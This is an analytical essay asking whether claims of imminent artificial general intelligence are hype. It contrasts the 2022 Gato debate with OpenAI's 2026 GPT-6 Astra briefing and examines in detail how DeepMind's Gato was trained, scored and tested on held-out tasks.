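# Are claims of imminent artificial general intelligence hype? The evidence from DeepMind's Gato to 2026

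## What has been claimed about AGI, and what would make a claim hype

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, is limited to particular tasks. A chess program may beat every human player and still be unable to do anything else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that lead the field, have pursued AGI for more than a decade. From time to time someone at one of them announces that AGI is close or has arrived, and critics reply that the announcement is hype. The two announcements central to this dispute followed DeepMind's release of a system called Gato in May 2022 and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

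### The 2022 thread and the 2026 briefing

DeepMind presented Gato as a "generalist", a single neural network with one set of learned weights that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI* (2022), technology journalist Tristan Greene wrote that Gato might be the most advanced system of its kind in the world. But he also thought it made AGI look unlikely within his readers' lifetimes, because neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had yet built an AI that could learn new things without training. He compared Gato to a console with 600 games stored on it, whereas AGI would be like one game that a person could play 600 ways.

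Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher and co-author of Gato, answered on Twitter the next day. His thread, which The Next Web reprinted in full, began: "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Scaling normally means giving a model more parameters (the adjustable weights), more data or more computing power without changing its basic design. De Freitas's list of remaining work was broader. He wanted models that were bigger, safer, more efficient in their use of computing power and faster at producing output. He also wanted smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of input and output, such as images or sound), "INNOVATIVE DATA", and progress on "on/offline", presumably learning from live interaction as well as from recorded data. He said that solving these "scaling challenges" would deliver AGI. Research on them was still necessary, and he gave the example of S4, a network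 design for handling very long sequences. He said the field could do without "Philosophy about symbols", a jab at researchers who think an intelligent machine needs built-in machinery for manipulating symbols.

The slogan is a much stronger claim than the list. On its own, it suggests that the only remaining job was to buy more computers, but the list includes open research problems. S4 is also a change of design, which the strict sense of "scaling" excludes. De Freitas gave no date.

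The 2026 claim came with more hedging. Astra is a model that operates ordinary software, such as browsers, spreadsheets and engineering programs, on a user's behalf. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters before the release on 3 September and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, records a more tentative answer when he was asked whether the model marked the arrival of AGI: "I think it might be about this model." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes another account of the briefing, in which Brockman conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in the company's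 agreement with Microsoft, and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Horne (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, but quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman left the verdict "up to the reader".

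Journalists differed in how strong a claim they attributed to OpenAI. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, wrote that the company said Astra "meaningfully approximates" AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company thought the model likely marked the start of AGI. Anyone who calls the September claim hype therefore has to say whether they mean Brockman's personal belief, the company's position or a headline.

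Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less consistent. In January 2025 he wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by that August he was telling CNBC, "I think it's not a super useful term" (Sun, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance*). Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, treated this change as part of a wider shift in the industry's mood. Windows Central reported that he suggested on one podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by". On another, according to the Chinese journalist 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he judged AGI to be very close, with GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, near the threshold.

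Under any one definition, AGI cannot have already passed and still be approaching. Siegler's explanation is that "AGI" has become a marketing term, which OpenAI can use to its advantage with no downside. A kinder explanation is that Altman used the term to mean different things on different occasions. Both could be true, and both depend on the term having no settled meaning.

### How the meaning of AGI moved

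In the 1990s a small group of researchers championed AGI during an "AI winter", one of the field's periodic slumps. Ben Goertzel, one of them, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people took you for a "nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. The group wanted the field to be ambitious again. They saw nothing special about human-level intelligence, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", and expected machines to pass it and reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), intelligence well beyond any person's.

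OpenAI's charter later defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is demanding in some ways, because a system has to do better than people in most kinds of paid work. Read literally, that includes a great deal of physical work. But the standard is lax in other ways, since it leaves out how the system learns and whether it is creative or conscious. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition differently, as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A system could meet that description by reasoning better than people in every exam, and still fall short of the charter because it cannot complete a job from start to finish.

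Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University set a much lower bar. They argued in a 2023 essay that the large language models of the time were already AGI. A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a passage of text. To do this one task well, a model has to pick up grammar and a good deal about the world, and the models could then do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities too.

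This view depends on a distinction between how general a system is and how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The earliest large language models were barely articulate, but users could ask them almost any kind of question. If AGI means generality, those models qualified. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine has a soul.

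The weakness is that this counts a system as general if it attempts nearly everything, however badly. Greene denied that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of that early kind, had any general intelligence. He required that a system be able to learn new things without prior training. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, objects on grounds of efficiency. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better, without having to take in the whole internet first.

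Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on which test is used. It easily passes the one Agüera y Arcas and Norvig proposed, since weaker models had passed it years before. It fails Bach's because OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 specialised processors, in the largest training run in the company's history.

It is less clear whether Astra meets Greene's requirement. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, and solving those looks like the ability Greene found missing in 2022. Franzen cautions that OpenAI used its own test setup (the software, tools and instructions around a model) and that competing models may have run under different ones. Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it is faster than he is but does nothing he could not do himself, and he still finds no creative spark in it. That speed would matter a lot under OpenAI's charter, though it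 may matter little to someone who set out to build a thinking machine.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about AGI often go wrong because the two sides are discussing different propositions. At least three are in circulation:

- **Arrival:** AGI is here. Brockman's "we're there" is a claim of this kind.
- **Timing:** AGI is a few years off. Altman's "very close" belongs here.
- **Method:** the present way of building AI, carried further, will reach AGI. This is what de Freitas asserted.

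Each of these claims can be true without the others, except that if AGI is already here and was built by the present method, the method claim is true as well. The present method might lead to AGI only after forty years of building power stations and chip factories, in which case de Freitas was right and anyone expecting AGI this decade is wrong. Or AGI might come within three years through an idea nobody has had yet, and then the short forecast would be right but de Freitas would be wrong.

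The 2022 exchange was partly a misunderstanding of this sort. De Freitas made a claim about method, but Greene took it as a claim about timing and replied that "the game is over" suggested an immediate or near-term future that made no sense to him. His main evidence was that Gato, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were unreliable. That is good evidence against arrival in 2022, which de Freitas had not asserted. It also counts somewhat against the method claim, but only with a further argument that more scale and better memory would not fix the unreliability. Greene argued this only briefly, saying it was unclear how scaling could fix such faults and that human problems often have no single solution for a system to learn.

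Different evidence would settle each claim. Testing the claim that AGI has arrived requires a definition of AGI and a measurement of an existing system against it. A claim about timing depends on trends and on the past accuracy of forecasts that extrapolate such trends. The claim about method is the hardest to test, because a failure in today's system may be a permanent limit or may disappear in the next model, and nobody can tell which from a single system.

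### What makes a claim hype

A claim is hype when it conveys much more confidence to an ordinary listener than the evidence available to the speaker warrants. Whether the claim later comes true does not affect whether it is hype.

A claim about AGI is hype if it is made with more confidence than the evidence supports, even if it turns out to be true. Suppose that the evidence in some year warrants a 30% chance that a given method will produce AGI. A researcher who announces that it certainly will is engaging in hype, though the prediction has a 30% chance of coming true. A colleague who looks at the same evidence and says "probably not" is making a sober statement, even if the method later succeeds.

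The outcome of a prediction is still some evidence of how good the speaker's grounds were. If critics think the evidence warranted 30% confidence and supporters think it warranted 90%, a correct prediction triples the odds that the supporters judged the evidence correctly (0.9 divided by 0.3), while a failed one shifts the odds towards the critics by a factor of seven (0.7 divided by 0.1). Someone who began with a firm opinion could reasonably keep it after either result. A long run of predictions from the same source is much stronger evidence, because a person who expresses near-certainty a hundred times and is right thirty times has been overstating their confidence.

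One difficulty in applying the definition to real speakers is that *p* depends on what the speaker knew, and people inside a laboratory know more than people outside it. De Freitas had worked on Gato, and OpenAI's staff had been testing Astra before the public could use it. A statement may therefore look inflated to an outsider but be reasonable for the person who made it. The outsider is still entitled to ask for the evidence and to withhold belief until it appears.

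The other difficulty is vagueness. If AGI is a "spiritual concept", no evidence can count for or against its arrival, and *p* cannot be given a value. Listeners will supply their own meaning, often a strong one. A fair remedy is to hold speakers to the definition their own organisation has published, unless they offer another. By the charter's definition, Brockman's "we're there" means that Astra does better than people at most economically valuable work. At the launch, OpenAI presented demonstrations, such as formatting a legal contract while booking a tennis court, and benchmark scores. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task. That is impressive, but it is weak evidence for a claim about most of the economy. Fried observed that day that it remained to be seen how well Astra would do such work in the real world without critical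 errors. Brockman's remark was true by the definition of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, but by that definition AGI had already existed for some years.

The definition also leaves out financial interest, because people may describe the evidence accurately or overstate it whether or not they have a financial stake. Having a stake is still a reason to check their claims more carefully.

Sceptics can overstate too. Greene wrote in his reply to de Freitas that he feared AGI was decades further off, perhaps centuries. To his credit, he expressed this as a fear, but he based it on the faults of three systems that existed in May 2022. Those faults are weak evidence of what engineers would be able to build by 2050, let alone in the century after.

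## How Gato works and how well it did the tasks it was trained on

Gato applies the design of a language model to more than language. A language model predicts the next token, which is a numbered piece of text. DeepMind's researchers also turned images, button presses and robot movements into tokens, so that one network could learn from all of them in the same way. The network was small even for 2022. It had about 1.2 billion parameters, while GPT-3, released two years earlier, had 175 billion. The researchers kept it small so that it could react fast enough to control a real robot arm.

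### One sequence of tokens

A standard program splits text into words and word fragments, each with its own number from 0 to 31,999. Button presses in a game are already whole numbers. Gato cuts an image into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels and reads them row by row, so an image of 80 by 64 pixels becomes 20 patches. A small image-processing network converts each patch directly into a vector (a row of values), without first assigning it a number from a list. The main network handles every token as a vector.

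Joint angles and torques (the twisting forces that move a joint) are harder, because they can take any value and a token has to come from a fixed list. Gato rounds them into 1,024 bins. Sensor readings vary enormously in size, so it first compresses them with a logarithm:

$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(|x|\mu + 1)}{\log(M\mu + 1)}, \qquad \mu = 100,\quad M = 256$$

Here $x$ is the reading, $\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ is its sign, and the constants $\mu$ and $M$ set how strongly the formula compresses large values. The formula maps readings between −256 and 256 to values between −1 and 1, and Gato clips any result outside that range.

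For a joint bent to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, the top of the fraction is log(51), or 3.93, and the bottom is log(25,601), or 10.15, which gives 0.387. That is 69.4% of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls in bin 710 of the 1,024 (counting from zero). Text uses the token numbers below 32,000, so Gato adds 32,000 to the bin number, and the joint angle becomes token 32,710.

The logarithm makes the bins narrow where small differences matter. Near zero a bin covers about 0.0002 radians, near 0.5 it covers about 0.01, and for a reading of around 100 it covers about 2 units. The torques Gato outputs already lie between −1 and 1, so Gato does not apply the logarithm to them. A torque of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

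For each moment of an episode (one run through a task), Gato's sequence contains what the agent observed, then a separator, then what the agent did. In a game with 80-by-64 images and one button press at a time, each moment takes up 22 tokens (20 for image patches, one for the separator and one for the action). The network can process 1,024 tokens at once, enough for 46 such moments.

### Learning by imitation

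The network itself is a transformer, the design behind most language models, in which the processing of each token draws on the tokens before it. Gato's training consisted of adjusting its parameters to reduce this quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\mathcal{B}) = -\sum_{b=1}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\!\left(s_l^{(b)} \mid s_1^{(b)},\dots,s_{l-1}^{(b)}\right)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters.
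- $\mathcal{B}$ is a batch of $|\mathcal{B}|$ training sequences (512 in Gato's case), each $L$ = 1,024 tokens long.
- $s_l^{(b)}$ is token number $l$ in sequence number $b$.
- $p_\theta(\dots)$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, given all the tokens before it.
- $m(b,l)$ is the mask. It equals 1 if the token is text or an action, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the recorded player pressed "fire". The token adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave that button a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. The image patches add nothing because their mask is 0, so in the game above only one token in 22 contributes to the loss. Gato was therefore trained to predict which action follows a given picture, but not what the next picture would look like.

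The formula also contains no reward, such as a game's score or whether the robot's tower stayed up. Gato learned its control tasks by copying recordings of other agents, most of them specialists trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. For BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the recordings came from a hand-written program that had information an ordinary player lacks.

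The researchers used reward only to choose which recordings to train Gato on. They kept episodes that earned at least 80% of the "expert return", the specialist's highest average over up to a thousand consecutive episodes. If a specialist's best average was 500 points a game, Gato trained only on games of 400 points or more. Its training data therefore included few of the mistakes the specialist had made while learning.

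Gato's scores on these tasks therefore show that one network can store hundreds of skills at once, which was a real engineering result, but not that Gato would have found a winning strategy by playing, because somebody had to build a competent player of each kind first.

DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) explains that the operator starts Gato with a prompt, such as a recorded demonstration. The prompt can identify the task, since the same simulated arm may have to open a drawer in one task and press a button in another. The first observation follows the prompt. Gato then calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one, which becomes the first part of the action. It adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process until the action is complete. The software decodes the action and carries it out, the environment returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats.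 Gato's parameters stay fixed throughout, so it retains nothing of a demonstration that has dropped out of its 1,024-token window.

### What the 604 tasks were

Gato's 604 training tasks consist of 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text and images. The control tasks are much less varied than one might expect from their number.

| Source | Control tasks counted |
|---|---|
| DM Lab: levels of one 3D environment, seen in first person | 254 |
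| DM Control Suite: simulated bodies and mechanisms, in four versions | 110 |
| Atari games | 79 |
| BabyAI: following written instructions in a grid world | 46 |
| Meta-World: a simulated robot arm handling objects | 45 |
| Modular RL: simulated walkers with different sets of limbs | 38 |
| Procgen: computer-generated video games | 16 |
| Five smaller sources, including block stacking | 8 |

DM Lab supplies 43% of the control tasks. Its levels differ in layout and goal but share the same view and controls. The 110 Control Suite entries are variations on about thirty tasks. In one version the agent receives the positions of the joints, in another it sees images, and in the other two the researchers randomly altered the physical properties of the bodies. An agent that could handle only these two families would cover 364 of the 604 tasks, or 60%, but few people would call it general.

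But the task count also understates the variety of Gato's training. One of the eight text and image datasets, a vast collection of web pages, books, news articles and computer code, counts as one task, the same as a single maze, though predicting such text involves far more varied knowledge. Text and images together made up about 15% of the training mix.

Gato was trained on 596 control tasks, or eleven if each environment counts as one task. Neither count is more correct, because there is no objective rule for where one task ends and another begins. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) objects more broadly that any fixed set of tasks amounts to one specific task, which is to score well on that set. Only further experiments can show whether a good score carries over to anything else.

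Researchers who try to grade generality have looked for better measures than a count of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares two such schemes. Morris and colleagues grade a system by the minimum level of performance it reaches across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider how many tasks it masters and how diverse they are. The figure of 604 counts Gato's tasks but doesn't measure their diversity or Gato's minimum performance across them. DeepMind published the full list, so nobody who read it was deceived, but someone who read only the headline and took 604 to mean that many separate abilities would have overestimated the system.

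### Scores on the training tasks

The researchers ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and placed its average on a scale where 0% is an agent acting at random and 100% is the expert that supplied the recordings:

$$\text{expert score} = \frac{\text{Gato} - \text{random}}{\text{expert} - \text{random}} \times 100\%$$

Gato's scores are percentages on a scale where random play is 0% and expert play is 100%. If random play earns 10 points and the expert earns 410, Gato needs 210 points to score 50%. It scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. The researchers gave the total as 604, but that includes text, image and real-robot tasks, which can't be scored on this scale. The share is about three-quarters with or without them.

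The meaning of half an expert's score depends on the task. If the expert agent scores ten times as much as a person on an Atari game, half its score is still five times the person's. On a task that a robot arm either completes or fails, half the expert's score may mean failing half the time.

In DM Lab, the "expert" was a single agent, not a separate specialist for each level. The researchers trained it on 18 tasks and then recorded it playing all the levels without further training. Gato came close to this agent's performance on more than 200 levels, which make up nearly half of the 450 successes. On most of those levels, Gato was imitating an agent that had never practised them and was already something of a generalist within DM Lab.

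Results elsewhere were uneven:

- **Atari:** Gato reached the average human score or better on 23 games, and more than doubled it on 11. The main Atari set has 51 games, so it fell short of the average person on more than half of them.
- **BabyAI:** it scored over 80% on all but three levels, where it got 59%, 74% and 75%. The 75% came on the hardest level, on which two earlier systems had scored 77% and 90% after training on that level alone with a million demonstrations.
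- **Meta-World:** it passed 50% on 44 of the 45 tasks and 80% on 35, but passed 90% on only three.
- **DM Control Suite:** on the 30 standard tasks, it passed 50% on 21 and 80% on 18. Only three tasks fell between those marks, so Gato mostly did either well or badly.

Gato also did about as well as a published system built for the job at stacking blocks with a real robot, using shapes that had appeared in training. An earlier version of Gato succeeded 75.6% of the time on average, against 74.6% for the other system. The gap was much larger on some sets of blocks. Gato succeeded 58% of the time on one set, against 75.6% for the other system, but led by 95.1% to 78.3% on another.

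Averages often hide large differences between kinds of task. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes an agent that scored 43.1% overall, but 61.3% on tasks in online forums and 14.6% on managing web content. The survey recommends publishing the standard deviation across categories alongside the average. Gato's developers also reported results by domain, which are more informative than the figure of 450.

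DeepMind's researchers published samples instead of scores for conversation and image captions. They showed the first three captions Gato produced for each picture, but picked the dialogues by hand. They wrote that Gato's replies were usually relevant but often "superficial or factually incorrect", and expected more scale to help. The evidence was weakest for open-ended conversation, which is the closest of Gato's tasks to what most people mean by general intelligence.

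### Specialists built the same way

The researchers also trained two agents with Gato's architecture, each on a single domain. They called these agents specialists, although each still had to learn dozens of tasks.

The Atari agent had 1.2 billion parameters, the same as Gato, and trained on the 51 games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. In the seven games where the Atari agent fell short, the players that supplied its training data also scored below the human average, so an agent that imitated them had little chance of beating it.

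On Meta-World, an agent with 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth of Gato's size, succeeded 96.6% of the time across all 50 tasks. This comparison with Gato is looser than the Atari one, because the small agent learned from different recordings, received different inputs, and was measured by success rate rather than expert score. Still, the result shows that the architecture could learn this domain almost perfectly at that size.

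Gato, which was trained on all the tasks, did much worse on Atari than a model of the same design and size trained only on Atari.

### Would a bigger Gato have closed the gap?

The researchers' main explanation was limited capacity. A network of fixed size that has to learn 604 tasks has less room for each, and they thought the Atari specialist's success suggested that a larger Gato would do better. Another possible remedy they named was offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recordings, as Gato did, but also estimates how much reward each action leads to, so that the network can favour the better actions in its data. In the wider dispute, the claim that "it's all about scale now" depends on something like the capacity explanation being true.

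The Atari comparison doesn't test whether Gato's size limited its performance, because Gato and the specialist agent were the same size and differed in their training data. About a fifth of Gato's training examples came from Atari games, compared with all of the specialist's. Gato may have had too few parameters to learn every task well. But it may simply have had too little practice at Atari, in which case longer training would have helped without adding parameters. Or learning the other tasks may have kept disrupting what it had learned about Atari, and it isn't obvious in advance whether a larger network would fix that. A proper test would train generalists and specialists at several sizes on equal amounts of Atari data, then check whether the gap between their scores narrows as they grow. DeepMind did train Gato at three sizes, and its scores rose with size, but it didn't train matching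 specialists, so there was no way to tell whether the gap narrowed.

Later experiments give the capacity explanation some support. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, trained single networks of up to a billion parameters on families of simulated tasks, 283 tasks in all. They found that as the networks grew, an adjustment that helped one task was less likely to hurt another. Their multi-task agents outperformed leading single-task learners. The networks' design also mattered, since conventional networks got worse when the researchers enlarged them. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, found however that enlarging a plain network was enough to match or beat more elaborate designs on Meta-World, though the gains tapered off. Both groups trained their networks by trial and error instead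 of imitation, so their results apply only loosely to Gato.

The experiment closest to Gato, however, suggests that a network of its size could have done much better on the Control Suite tasks. *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2024) reused Gato's recordings of these tasks to train a network of about a billion parameters, slightly smaller than Gato. Gato had averaged 63.6% of expert performance. The new network reached 75.8% by imitating successful episodes. It reached 84.6% when it also learned to estimate future reward but still chose its actions by imitation, and 87.7% when it used those estimates to improve its choices. A version tuned separately for each dataset reached 92.1%, closing more than three-quarters of Gato's gap with the experts.

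This improvement can't all be credited to offline reinforcement learning. The clearest measure of what it added is the rise from 84.6% to 87.7%, and the margins of error on those two figures overlap. Springenberg and colleagues had also redesigned the network and trained it on 132 control and robotics tasks, with no Atari games or general text taking up its capacity. The narrower mix of training data may account for much of the improvement, which would fit the capacity explanation after all.

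*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) reports near-human performance from one agent across 40 Atari games, using offline reinforcement learning and at most 80 million parameters. Larger versions did better, so capacity helped there too, but an agent evidently didn't need to be nearly as large as Gato to play dozens of games respectably. It remained unknown how large it would need to be if it also had to chat and stack blocks.

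More recent generalist systems have sometimes done about as well as specialists. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), a single agent got a higher average score on 26 Atari games than 26 separately trained specialists, though its median was slightly lower. In robotics, however, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that multi-task models still fell short of single-task experts on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. When training covered 64 tasks, one of the two training methods tested barely improved on the starting model.

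## What happened when Gato met new tasks

DeepMind's researchers hypothesised that a single agent could become competent at a large number of tasks, and that such an agent "can be adapted with little extra data" to succeed at many more. Gato's scores on its training tasks bear on the first hypothesis. The second matters more to the dispute over AGI, because a network that has copied 604 skills may be no better at learning another than an untrained network. But if broad training reduces the data needed to learn each new task, steadily adding tasks and parameters has some prospect of covering most of what people can do.

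Transfer is the effect that training on some tasks has on learning a new one. It is positive if the earlier training helps and negative if it hinders.

### Why Gato could not learn from a demonstration

The researchers wanted to teach Gato new tasks through its prompt. GPT-3, a language model, could sometimes pick up a task from a few written examples, with no change to its parameters. The equivalent for Gato was to record somebody performing the new task, put the recording in the prompt and let the network continue in the same way. But recordings are long, and processor memory limited Gato's context window to 1,024 tokens.

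The block-stacking robot shows how severe the limit was. It has two cameras, each producing images of 128 by 128 pixels, which Gato cuts into patches of 16 by 16:

$$2 \times \left(\frac{128}{16}\right)^2 = 128 \text{ image tokens per step}$$

The position of the arm and gripper, the separator and the action take up more tokens. DeepMind lists about 980 million tokens for 15,700 episodes on the real robot, each 400 steps long, which gives the total per step:

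$$\frac{980{,}000{,}000}{15{,}700 \times 400} \approx 156 \text{ tokens per step}, \qquad \frac{1{,}024}{156} \approx 6.6 \text{ steps}$$

The robot takes 20 steps a second, so Gato's context window covers about a third of a second. A complete 20-second episode comes to about 62,000 tokens, roughly 61 times what the window could hold.

On the real robot, Gato had even less information to work from, because the researchers cut its context to a single time step to keep it fast enough. The full-size network still slightly exceeded its time limit.

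In new environments, Gato did not do significantly better with demonstration prompts than without them. The researchers attributed this to its short context window. That explanation is good for tasks with cameras but less convincing for tasks without them. In cartpole, a simulation in which the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart, each step needs only seven tokens (five sensor readings, a separator and an action), so the window holds 146 steps of a 1,000-step episode. DeepMind gave no breakdown by task, so it is unclear whether these longer excerpts helped.

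Even a longer context window might not have let Gato learn new tasks from demonstrations. In training, each prompt came from the same task as the sequence that followed, so Gato could use it to recognise a familiar task but never had to learn an unfamiliar skill from it.

### Four tasks kept out of training

The researchers turned to fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data for a new task. Unlike prompting, it changes the network's parameters. They had kept all the data for four tasks out of Gato's training:

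- **cartpole.swingup**, from the DM Control Suite: swing a hanging pole upright by moving the cart beneath it.
- **assembly-v2**, from Meta-World: use a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg.
- **order_of_apples_forage_simple**, from DM Lab: walk around a 3D world collecting green apples before the gold one.
- **boxing**, from Atari: land more punches than the opponent.

DeepMind's researchers compared four networks to find out which part of Gato's earlier training helped with new tasks. The first had trained on all of Gato's data, the second only on data from the new task's domain (other Atari games, for example, when the new task was boxing), and the third only on text and images, with no control tasks. The fourth had no earlier training. The researchers had to train new networks for most of these comparisons, so they used a version of Gato with 364 million parameters,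 less than a third of the full size.

They then fine-tuned each network on between one and 1,000 demonstrations, drawn from a specialist's 2,000 best episodes. They repeated the draw three times because a network that learns from only one or three episodes depends heavily on which ones it gets.

| Held-out task | All data, compared with same domain only | Text and images only, compared with starting from scratch |
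|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Better | No benefit |
| Assembly | Slightly better | Worse |
| Apples | No visible difference | Better |
| Boxing | Both did worse than starting from scratch | Worse |

The cartpole and assembly results are the best evidence in Gato's favour. On both tasks, training on all the data worked best and training on data from the same domain came second. The gap on assembly was small, but it appeared at every number of demonstrations. Training on text and images alone didn't help on cartpole and hurt on assembly, so the extra benefit probably came from control tasks in other domains.

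On the apple task, the network trained only on DM Lab already came close to the maximum reward of 19. Other data could hardly have improved on that, so the tie is not evidence that training on more varied data was useless. Training on text and images did help on this task. The researchers suggested that DM Lab's scenes look enough like photographs for a network to reuse what it learned from captioning pictures, whereas cartpole and assembly involve no images.

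Pretraining clearly failed on boxing. The network trained from scratch did better than every pretrained one, including the one pretrained on other Atari games. DeepMind hypothesized that boxing looks very different from the rest of the data. That could explain why pretraining didn't help, but it doesn't fully explain why it hurt. Perhaps a few demonstrations aren't enough to undo what a network learned in pretraining, though the experiment didn't test this.

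The boxing result also complicates the idea that transfer works within a domain and fails outside it. Atari games share a console and controller but may have little else in common. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes between changes of map, where the rules stay the same, changes of mode, where the objectives or rules differ, and changes of game. The apple task took place in a world that the DM Lab network had already been trained in, so it was nearer to a new map or mode, while boxing was a new game. The survey also treats fine-tuning and use without further training as tests of different forms of transfer, and these four tasks tested only fine-tuning.

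### How much four tasks can establish

Commentators have read these results in opposite ways. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as unimpressive that one giant network could do the work of 600 small ones but called the evidence of generalisation "fascinating". It noted that the fine-tuned model had beaten models trained specifically for the task in three cases out of four. The count is right, but those models were weak rivals because they had seen only the same handful of demonstrations, whereas an ordinary specialist model practises a task for millions of steps. On the apple task, moreover, training on Gato's full range of tasks gave no visible benefit over training on DM Lab alone.

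*REGENT* (2024), which introduces a rival generalist agent, gives a more pessimistic account, saying that Gato struggles to transfer to an unseen Atari game whatever its earlier training. One game, boxing, is weak evidence about Atari games in general. But *REGENT* also reports that JAT, an open-source version of Gato, did not improve meaningfully after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations from an unfamiliar environment. That makes it less likely that boxing was just an unlucky choice.

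TMLR, the machine-learning journal that published the Gato paper, gave it the journal's first Outstanding Certification in July 2023. The award recognised the whole paper, so it is weak evidence of how strong the transfer results are.

The experiment included only one task per domain, so it can't show whether the boxing result was peculiar to that game or would hold for Atari games generally. All four tasks also came from domains that Gato had trained on, with a familiar format and controls, although DeepMind described them as a test of out-of-distribution ability, meaning ability on tasks unlike the training data. An agent that learned cartpole quickly after practising on other simulated bodies might still fail in a new kind of environment.

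Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because the researchers evaluated only one trained model in each case. Repeating the training would have cost too much. They reported no statistically significant variation between models on parts of their benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring about the larger differences, but a small gap like the one on assembly deserves more caution.

The scoring was also generous. During fine-tuning, the researchers tested each network every 100 updates, averaged the scores over five consecutive tests of ten runs each, and reported the highest average. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good a network is. All four histories were scored this way, so their ranking may not have changed, but someone with ten demonstrations and a real robot could not run thousands of trials to find the best point to stop fine-tuning.

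DeepMind also didn't take the specialist closest to each new task, fine-tune it, and compare it with Gato. That comparison matters to anyone deciding whether to train a Gato, because the specialist would usually be smaller and need less computing power to run. There is no specialist network to fine-tune when the recordings come from people or hand-written programs. Even then, a developer could train a network only on recordings of related tasks, and the "same domain only" results suggest that this would often capture most of the benefit.

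### Stacking unfamiliar blocks

The results with the robot arm were more encouraging. All the stacking data in Gato's training showed the arm putting a red block on a blue one, and the researchers tested Gato on five sets of blocks whose shapes it had never seen. Without fine-tuning, it succeeded 50.2% of the time on the real robot, against 49% for a comparable published stacking system. The two were also about level on familiar shapes, where both succeeded more often.

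Fine-tuning quickly improved on this. After ten episodes with the new shapes, Gato matched the agent that had supplied the demonstrations, and after 100 or 1,000 it did better. Its performance fell slightly after 5,000. Ten episodes take just over three minutes of robot time, which is very little data by the standards of the field. However, that agent had trained only on the original shapes, so Gato had not matched an expert on the new ones.

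The researchers then changed the task to stacking the blue block on the green one. They used a 3D mouse to steer the real arm through 500 demonstrations, which took two hours and 45 minutes, and added simulated examples as 10% of the fine-tuning mix. Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network that learned the task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. That network usually moved the arm towards the blue block and sometimes got the block onto the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

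The gap is too large to be chance, so Gato's earlier training clearly helped. Gato had already been trained on 15,700 real episodes and about 387,000 simulated ones of the same kind of arm stacking blocks. Reaching, gripping and letting go without toppling the pile are much the same whatever colour the blocks are. The network trained from scratch had to learn these skills from 500 examples. The comparison therefore shows that training on stacking helps with new stacking tasks, but not whether training on Atari, chat or image captions contributed anything.

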